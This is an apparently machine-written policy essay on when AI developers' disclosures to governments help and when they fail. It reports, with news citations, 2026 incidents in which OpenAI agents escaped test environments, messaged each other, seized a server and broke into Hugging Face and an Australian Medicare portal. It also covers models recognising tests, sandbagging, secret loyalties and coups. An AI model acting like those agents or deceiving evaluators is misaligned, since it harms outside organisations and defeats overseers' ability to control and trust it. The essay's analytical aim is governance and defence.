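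## Scenarios in which disclosure to governments helps

Officials in California and the EU now receive much more information about frontier models than they did in 2023. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that if developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, developers can make better decisions about risk and policymakers can write more targeted rules. Kolt and Anderljung's co-authors include Gillian Hadfield and Lennart Heim, who have also worked on registers and compute thresholds, and researchers at Google DeepMind. A report has no effect unless someone uses it, so its value depends on what happens before and after the developer sends it.

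### Five conditions for a useful report

A report to a government reduces a risk only if five conditions hold:

1. The developer knows the fact. A company that has never tested a model for cyberattack has no results to report, however honest it is.
2. The rule covers the model and the fact. Companies can complete New York's register, for example, without naming a single model.
3. The report is true and timely. An accurate warning is of little use once thieves have copied the model.
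4. The recipient can judge it. Officials need enough expertise to tell a strong test from a weak one.
5. The recipient has the power and the will to act.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a new law made one of them certain, the chance would rise only to 0.8⁴, or 41%.

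| Invented chance of each condition | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| All five at 80% | 33% |
| One certain, four at 80% | 41% |
| Two certain, three at 80% | 51% |
| All five at 90% | 59% |
| Four at 80%, one at 20% | 8% |

Improving every condition modestly raises the total more than perfecting two of them. The largest gain comes from fixing a very weak condition, since raising the one at 20% to 80% quadruples the total. A government with no staff who can read the reports it receives would therefore gain more from hiring such staff than from requesting longer reports.

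In practice the conditions are not independent. With each at 80%, the overall chance could be as high as 80% if all the failures occurred in the same cases, or as low as zero if every failure occurred in a different one. Failures probably do cluster, because a developer that tests carefully is also more likely to report promptly. Clustering raises the average chance across developers, but it also means that reporting works worst for careless developers, the ones governments most need to hear from.

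There is some evidence that officials can judge what they receive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's AI agents by chaining several exploits and combining methods from cybersecurity and machine learning, according to OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own products.

The will to act is less reliable, because the officials who receive a developer's information may disagree about what it is for, as US officials do. In June 2026, White House officials asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials wanted security agencies to have more say over testing, while the White House adviser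 David Sacks warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment.

### Outsiders misuse a known capability

The scientists at the London IDAIS meeting feared that AI would help criminals and terrorists shut down hospitals, water supplies, electrical grids and air traffic control, according to the statement reproduced by Tsinghua AIR. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could still limit it. They wanted developers to give vetted defenders early access to new models, so that the defenders could repair weaknesses before wider release. They also wanted governments and industry to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and both measures work only if someone tells the defenders in time.

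OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether this can happen. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack in its safety framework. It told the public the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release. The official did not say when OpenAI had done so, or whether it had shared its test results.

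On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described some of the evidence. In one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. On a separate internal benchmark, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

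The American and British governments had both examined Astra before its release on 3 September. Sam Altman confirmed the American review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." The head of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that his staff had also tested the model before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

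The American review grew out of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

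Fortune (2026) reported that the White House decided to share its procedures only with companies that might take part, so the public knows little else about the review. It is unclear how long officials had Astra, what they found or whether they asked for changes. The restrictions on access are therefore weak evidence that telling the government made a difference. OpenAI's own framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and the company had announced a delay before the government is known to have acted.

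An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides clearer evidence of officials acting on what they had learned. The White House had previewed the model's abilities and in June asked OpenAI to release it initially only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 customers received access, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

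That episode shows that a government can be willing to act but lack a clear legal power to do so. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved of an OpenAI release. Informal pressure can work quickly, but it depends on who holds office, and a company cannot know in advance which facts will trigger it.

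Testing by the UK AISI produced information that OpenAI's own tests had not. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in tasks designed to tempt it to do so. AISI found that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source projects in 29.2% of its simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The two tests used different set-ups, so the results do not contradict each other. But an official who had read only OpenAI's results would have been more reassured than one whose colleagues had tested the model.

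AISI later tested Astra against a realistic simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra broke through in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Officials responsible for hospitals and power grids need results like these early, because they show that one generation of models can turn a network that looked safe into an easy target. AISI published the results on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release, though it may have warned British agencies sooner in confidence.

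In this scenario the capability report provides most of the benefit, especially when a government can also test the model. The safety framework gives the developer a reason to run the tests and a level at which to raise the alarm. A register would have added almost nothing, since every relevant official already knew about OpenAI.

Restricting a dangerous tool also takes it away from defenders. OpenAI conceded that the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The best response is to use early notice to decide which defenders get the model first. Trump's order lets officials and developers choose trusted partners together, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. It also sets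 up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Defenders who are not chosen still have to wait, so restrictions make most sense while attackers have no comparable model.

### Developers cut safety work because rivals do

A developer may want to finish its safety tests but skip some because it expects a rival to release first. Whether disclosure can help depends on why it skips them.

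Another invented example makes the difference clear. Two developers must each decide whether to finish their safety work. Each gains 4 points if both finish and 2 if both skip it. A developer that finishes while its rival skips gains nothing, and one that skips while its rival finishes gains 3. If a developer thinks the rival will finish with probability *p*, it expects:

- 4*p* points from finishing its own work;
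- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, points from skipping it.

Finishing the work is better for a developer only when *p*, the probability that its rival will be careful, is above two-thirds. A developer that puts *p* at 50% will therefore skip the work, even though both companies would be better off if both finished. If credible reports raise each company's estimate to 80%, both will finish without being forced to.

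Suppose that skipping while the rival is careful gains 5 points instead of 3. Skipping then brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the rival does. More information cannot solve this problem. A government would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining a company that skipped its tests or delaying its release.

The leading companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that at least some would prefer mutual caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that they signed a joint letter on pacing frontier AI development. Signing required little sacrifice, but OpenAI made a larger one by slowing its own work in August.

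The companies' frameworks already contain promises that depend on facts about rivals. Anthropic will delay in certain cases if there is strong evidence that its competitors are being careful, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a comparable system without them. Neither company can see much of what happens inside the other. A government that received comparable reports from both could confirm the relevant facts without revealing either company's secrets to the other. No government currently does this, and it would be a better use of the reports than storing them.

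Openness risks speeding up the race. A company that learns a rival is three months ahead may cut its own tests to catch up. Likewise, officials who learn that their country's lead has narrowed might press companies to go faster. Trump's order sets out a policy of strengthening America's "global AI dominance", and American developers are competing with increasingly capable Chinese open-source models as well as with each other. The Venice statement from IDAIS asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities, but a report about a powerful model is relevant to both safety and capabilities.

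Companies should share information about their safeguards widely but limit who sees information about their progress. Rivals need to know that a company finished its tests and that someone independent checked them, but not its release date or scores. The two kinds of information cannot be fully separated, because announcing a Critical rating also reveals that the company has a very capable model, but competitors would usually learn that at release anyway.

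Here the framework is the most useful document because it contains the promises that a rival could match. Reports then show whether the company kept them. Equal treatment by officials matters too. A source told Axios that the government had restricted GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Anthropic's most capable cyber model. If officials imposed the same limits on every model that capable, a careful company would lose nothing to its rivals by accepting them. These limits would not restrain a developer in another country, which is the main reason the scientists in Venice wanted states to agree on common measures.

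### A company advances inside its own walls

Governments that judge AI by the products on sale will be out of date if a company's best model is available only to its staff. The gap between internal and public models could grow quickly if the company uses its internal model for AI research, which produces a better model that then does more of the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported large increases in the share or amount of research work that AI does, so this is no longer a remote possibility.

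*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways internal use differs from public use, besides who has access: the company may run the model in a different configuration, give it privileged access to company systems and use it for high-stakes work. When a public model misbehaves, customers and journalists complain and the company often fixes it, but outsiders can't complain about a model they have never seen. Yet most legal duties begin only when the company releases the model.

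*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the shortage of information about internal deployment as a governance problem in itself. Its researchers had to work around that shortage. The report says some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but it also cites experts who saw internal use as a possible loophole. The confidential summaries in California's and New York's newer laws partly close that loophole.

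Public documents give only a partial view. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes a section on internal deployment. It also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first "externally released" model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached that level earlier. If one had, officials would have needed to know on the day OpenAI found out.

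Timing matters more here than in most other reporting. Suppose a company's research doubles in speed on 1 January. Under New York's quarterly schedule, officials might not receive the summary until 30 April. By then, the company would have made eight months' worth of progress at its old pace. A better rule would also require a report within days whenever an internal model crosses a capability threshold or the company's own estimate of its research speed rises by a set amount.

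A useful report could fit on a few pages. It would identify the most capable model in internal use, the date staff first used it, and the systems its agents can reach. It would also include how much of the company's research the model leads, measured on a scale that other companies also use, and how much computing power the company gives to AI-run research. Officials could check the computing power figure by consulting compute providers' records or, if they had the right, inspecting the company's own data centres.

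The capability report is therefore the most important part, provided it covers unreleased models. A register could support it by listing each model from its first internal use, so that officials know which reports to expect. Existing registers do not do this.

A government that receives reports on internal models might learn that a company is rapidly automating its research and have no power to intervene. No American law yet lets officials halt a model's internal use because they consider it too dangerous. This objection to reporting is harder to answer than the familiar one about trade secrets, which governments can partly address with confidentiality rules like those in Trump's order.

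Even so, officials can act on the information in other ways. They can ask to test the model, begin strengthening public networks before its release, and check whether the company is following the parts of its published framework that cover internal use. In New York and California, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company is not following them. Lawmakers also need the information to decide what further powers would be reasonable, but they may act too slowly to keep up with the research. Altman told Axios that when he first testified in 2023 he expected Congress to establish a basic framework for advanced AI, and more than three years later it had not.

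### A state prepares for an emergency

The contingency plans that the Venice signatories called for would depend on facts about how AI systems work. Officials cannot easily collect these facts in the first hours of a crisis, so it helps to have them beforehand.

| What officials need to know | Why they need it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the company can stop the model at any hour | To give one clear instruction | The developer, through a register |
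| Which data centres run it | To cut it off if the company cannot | Compute providers and the developer |
| Which hospitals, banks and utilities rely on it | To avoid causing a second emergency by shutting it down | The developer and its customers |
| Who holds copies of its parameters | To judge whether stopping one copy would be enough | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| What it can do without safeguards | To decide how much disruption is justified | Capability reports and government testers |
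| Which warning signs have already appeared | To tell an isolated fault from a pattern | Incident reports from every developer |

Existing registers and proposals supply only some of the information governments would need in an emergency. New York's register has emergency contacts but no model names, and the fuller one that McKernon and colleagues designed would still omit client lists and data centre locations. Those omissions make sense for routine oversight, because few officials need the details, but they would be among the first things officials asked for in an emergency. As a partial remedy, the Venice signatories proposed reporting where organisations had integrated AI into critical systems.

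Governments are most clearly needed to collect warning signs. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to track approaching threats. They listed seven signs of possible loss of control, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Their scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to level 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread.

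| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Failure of the controls, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

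The step from level 2 to level 3 shows why one company's reports are not enough. Five developers might each see a single strange incident and treat it as an exception. Only an organisation that received all five reports could see the pattern. The reporting rules would have to cover such incidents, though, and New York's definition leaves out many cases of loss of control in which nobody dies or is injured.

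Officials also need practice in interpreting this information. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published the scale, ran two exercises simulating elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded that people had a real gap in how they understood the consequences. The organisers were judging a few of their own sessions, but their conclusion is a good reason to run more before relying on any plan.

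The American response to Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can happen without agreed facts and criteria. Anthropic took the model offline under the export control directive of June 2026, days after unveiling it, and it was still unavailable two weeks later. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, said almost nobody in his industry believed the decision had a factual basis. Officials may have known things he did not. Few organisations could have come to depend on the model so soon after its release. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do serious damage if nobody knew which hospitals used it.

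Lawmakers have begun to consider a more formal power. In August, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Whatever the bill's final terms, officials could use such a power safely only if they had already collected most of the facts in the first table.

Registration matters most in this scenario. A framework describes how a company intends to respond, and a capability report indicates how bad the incident could become, but a register can identify the people and machines that run the model. The register would need to list individual models and stay current, because an emergency number that nobody answers wastes officials' time and is worse than having no number.

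A complete emergency file would also be dangerous if stolen, because it would show an attacker where the most powerful models run, which public services depend on them and how to switch them off. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping only contacts and model names in the central register. Each company would keep its own list of locations, customers and shutdown steps, and the law would require it to hand the list over within an hour of an emergency request. Officials should run unannounced drills to check that companies can meet this deadline.

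## Scenarios that disclosure to governments cannot reach

A government can have sensible reporting rules, skilled staff and a complete emergency file and still miss a serious danger. The developer may not know about the danger, or the people responsible for it may have no duty to report it. A report may also arrive after the damage is done, or the government may ignore or misuse it. Better disclosure would solve some of these problems, but others need a different remedy.

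### A model that behaves well in tests

Much of what a developer can tell a government about a model comes from tests, and test results are useful only if the model acts the same way in real use. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might behave well whenever it recognised a test and badly afterwards. The developer would then honestly report good results that gave the government a false picture of how the model behaves in use.

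Current models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older models.

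Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to a press release for the latest International AI Safety Report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell when they are being tested and alter their behaviour accordingly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that stating they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure.

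Tests can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability so that officials underestimate it. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse than usual in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, describes how an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a developer's frontier model was misaligned, because the model said so frequently that it was being tested as to make the results unreliable. Officials are better off knowing that a test failed than receiving a reassuring but unreliable result.

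A developer would file the same report of a clean test result whether or not dangerous models can recognise the test, but the result is weaker evidence of safety if they can. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a hidden dangerous tendency and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If most of the dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%.

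The best response is an independent audit by someone who can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers made a model behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internals. They had trained that model to act differently in tests, so the result doesn't show that auditors could do the same with a model that had developed the habit by itself.

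Audits of this kind would give officials better reason to believe the reports they would still rely on. Until the methods improve, developers also need precautions that work even if the model is misaligned, such as limiting the systems it can reach. These can take the place of disclosure because they protect people whether or not anyone has discovered the problem.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

A developer may also not know what its model has done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two outside organisations during internal work, and the company learned of both intrusions only afterwards.

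The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, during an internal OpenAI test of cyberattack ability. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then announced on 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about other suspicious activity on its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates.

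Some of the company's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cyber test whose agents were doing similar things, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the company found that agents had taken over an internal server. It made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

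The Medicare breach came before the attack on Hugging Face but took longer to discover. On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI agent was looking for figures on skin medicine spending in Victoria, Australia. It got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

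OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review earlier activity. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, and on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and initially rated the incident low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September.

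| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff first notice related warning signs | About 26 May | None reported |
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |

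The prime minister's office heard of the Medicare breach about 93 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It then took at least 29 days to send the email, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian authorities accounted for the last nine days. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, had it applied, would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, but it would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the breach.

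OpenAI's notice was not fully accurate, despite the long investigation. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. After further review, OpenAI issued an apology on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The version that IT-Online reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. By then, a briefing for the minister had repeated the earlier claim.

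OpenAI has since promised faster public reports. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a voluntary procedure with three tracks. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been on the track without a timetable.

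The six cases OpenAI published with the framework did not include Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* attributes the omission to the same slow track, on which OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". Security can be a good reason to repair a flaw before describing it. But OpenAI's firm deadlines apply to the simpler cases, while a government most needs to hear quickly about the cases that affect outsiders.

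Better monitoring is the most direct fix. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. A law could require developers to monitor internal models as closely as released ones and to keep the monitoring records, so that auditors could find what the company had missed.

Auditors also need to choose what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was reasonable for studying the attack, but it excluded the Medicare breach and the warning signs in May and June.

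Whistleblower protection could have helped in the Hugging Face case, because staff had seen related activity weeks before the attack. An employee who thought the response was too weak would have needed a safe way to tell someone outside the company. In the Medicare case, apparently nobody could have blown the whistle until August. Governments can also collect reports from victims, and the Hugging Face victims knew about the attack before the developer did. All these measures improve disclosure by giving someone an accurate fact to report.

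### Incidents and developers outside the rules

OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The incident did not clearly fit either category. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks without making it public.

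Official definitions of loss of control differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that the EU Code's definition does not necessarily imply irreversible loss, whereas the International AI Safety Report's involves having no clear path to regaining control. An incident that engineers ended after a week could therefore count under the Code's definition but not the Report's. A duty to report specified events, such as unauthorised access to outside systems, would avoid this inconsistency.

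People determined to stay hidden will not file disclosures, whatever definition the rules use. Officials may never learn who is running or modifying a copy of an open-weight model. Requiring people to register copies, as the Oxford signatories wanted, might bring in law-abiding businesses but not criminals. The last useful disclosure is therefore the original developer's pre-release report on what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

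Theft creates much the same problem. A company can report that someone has stolen its model's parameters, if it notices, but it cannot report what the thief does with them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the main model involved, moved the stored versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Nobody could do that with copies that thieves or the public already held.

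Small models can also go unregistered, because more efficient training lets developers build capable models with less compute than the registration threshold. Adding a capability threshold would bring these models onto the register only if their developers test them and report the results honestly.

Military and intelligence programmes may be legally exempt from disclosure requirements. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government presumably knows about its own programmes, so the people left uninformed are its public and other states. It has the least reason to disclose a system to the rival that the system is designed to defeat.

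A country outside an agreement can allow its developers to build models that would require registration elsewhere. The Venice signatories propose loss of market access as a penalty. This would matter to a company that sells abroad, but not to a secret state laboratory or one that a government fully funds.

For actors like these, the best responses are mostly alternatives to disclosure. Developers can secure unreleased parameters better and withhold the most dangerous models from open release. Governments can track advanced chips, use intelligence to look for covert programmes, and help hospitals and utilities defend themselves against attackers they cannot identify. A treaty could bring more countries into a reporting system, but it would make disclosure work only if members could verify one another's declarations. Insiders may be the only source of information about a well-hidden programme,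 and they are much harder to protect when the state they live in runs it.

The Hugging Face attack shows why defence deserves particular attention. The company stopped the intruder before it knew who was responsible. It got an explanation a week later because OpenAI found the connection and admitted it. OpenAI expects criminals, who would not volunteer such an explanation, to copy the method with many agents working together, and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat to businesses.

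### When the report comes too late

An honest and complete report can still describe a situation that no longer exists. New York's summaries of risk from internal use, for example, are due 30 days after each quarter ends. If a developer files on the due date, facts that emerge during the quarter could go unreported for about 75 days on average, and for about 120 days when they emerge at its start.

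How much this matters depends on how fast the model's abilities are growing. If an ability doubles every *T* days, then in the *D* days before the report arrives it grows by a factor of:

growth before the report arrives = 2^(*D* ÷ *T*)

The doubling times in this table are assumptions, and real abilities do not grow this smoothly.

| Delay before officials learn of it | Ability doubles every 120 days | Every 60 days | Every 30 days |
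|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.07 times |
| 75 days | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 120 days | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Officials reading a quarterly summary would have somewhat outdated information at the slowest rate. At the fastest, they might be planning for a system with a sixteenth of the ability that now exists. A three-day report would be nearly current at every rate.

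Quarterly summaries can come too late to give warning of an attack, as the events before the Hugging Face attack show. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet from OpenAI's research environment. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and the attack began 46 days later. New York's timetable did not apply in 2026, but if it had, the first-quarter summary would have been due on 30 April, before any of this happened, and the second-quarter summary on 30 July, after the attack was over.

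A report filed when a model is released could not have given any warning either, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted it had often held back findings about misaligned behaviour until it could collect several in one report or add them to a new model's system card. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed such incidents months after they happened.

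Governments could require a report as soon as a specific incident occurs, such as an agent escaping its test environment. Australia's government is moving in this direction. It plans an AI safety law for early 2027, and the assistant minister Andrew Charlton said incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Australia's ABC.

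Faster reporting helps only if officials can act on the reports in time. In the Medicare case, the agency needed five days to confirm a flaw that the developer had already described. If a model can become much more dangerous within a week, officials and developers have to agree beforehand on what to do. For instance, OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over an internal server. It resumed the tests within two days, and four days after that the agents began attacking Hugging Face. A rule agreed in advance could have kept OpenAI from resuming the tests until an outside specialist had checked its repairs.

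A rule like this largely replaces disclosure, because the developer stops before a government has read anything. Some pauses will follow false alarms and delay useful work, but these delays seem acceptable for a narrow set of events, such as agents gaining control of the systems meant to contain them.

### When the government is the danger

The scenarios so far involve a well-meaning government that receives disclosures but may lack information or time. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, including a country's own leaders, could use advanced AI to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse to take part. Leaders who could replace those people with obedient AI systems would need far less support.

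They describe two other dangers. Someone in charge of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it passes its security tests, enters government or military service and later acts for that person. A few officials or company leaders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, persuasion or planning. Both dangers are still hypothetical because they depend on systems more capable than today's.

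Confidential disclosure could make it easier for a government leader to seize power. Officials need a list of the most capable models, where they run and who controls them in an emergency, but a leader would need the same list to take over the models. Withholding all of this information from the state would not solve the problem, because it could help a lawful government stop plotters who run an AI company.

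Publication helps because it gives information to people the plotters do not control. Legislators could investigate, courts could act and journalists could ask questions. An officer deciding whether to obey an unlawful order would also have more reason to refuse if colleagues knew the same facts, which they could not learn from a confidential file.

Companies could publish who can give instructions to their most capable models, whether any customer has a version with fewer restrictions, what kinds of orders the models refuse, and how outsiders check for secret loyalties. These facts are the most useful for this purpose, and publishing them would not help anyone make a weapon. If national security justifies withholding some details from the public, companies could give them to a legislative committee that includes opposition members as well as to the executive.

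Publication informs people outside government, but it does little in a country where the government controls the press and courts, and it cannot expose a secret loyalty that the honest people at a company have missed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend audits for such loyalties, shared access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The last two measures don't depend on disclosure, because they make it harder for one group to control everything even if nobody discovers its plans.

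Confidential disclosure can fail even when a government isn't plotting anything, if it simply wants AI to advance faster. In September 2026, The Indian Express listed Donald Trump, his adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those arguing that the industry did not need new laws to make its technology safe. Officials who hold that view might read a report of a dangerous new ability mainly as good news about their country's lead, and nobody else could object because the report is confidential.

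When an incident becomes public, other authorities can act. Fifteen US states demanded that companies preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general began investigating, according to The Next Web. California could sue OpenAI whether or not the White House favoured speed. Once they know about a problem, customers can also stop using a product and foreign governments can restrict it.

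Governments may also want to keep an incident quiet for ordinary reasons. The Australian documents show that a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to disclose the Medicare breach unless both sides agreed. Officials were still investigating and had some reason to fear that early publicity would help an attacker. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach within days, but details of how his government handled it became public only in November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for the records.

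If a government does not act on a report, the best response is therefore to publish it after a short, fixed delay for urgent repairs. Whistleblower protection helps if the company or the government suppresses the report. Both measures help inform the public, but neither guarantees action, because the public may also decide that faster progress is worth the risk.

### When no single model is at fault

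*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI replaces people in these roles, leaders and institutions have less practical reason to listen to them.

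The argument continues in small steps, and each decision along the way can make sense to the person making it. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors follow. The government then gets less of its revenue from taxes on wages and uses AI for more of its own work. Citizens can still vote, but they have less bargaining power, and AI systems produce more of the news and arguments that inform their votes. Companies that profit from these changes gain influence over the laws that might reverse them.

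Suppose 1,000 companies each used AI to replace 0.05% of a country's paid work. Together they would replace half of it, though each company's share would look trivial. The AI systems could all follow instructions and pass honest safety tests, and their developers could file every required report on time. The main problem, the total amount of work replaced, would still be missing from the reports because it would not be a property of any one model.

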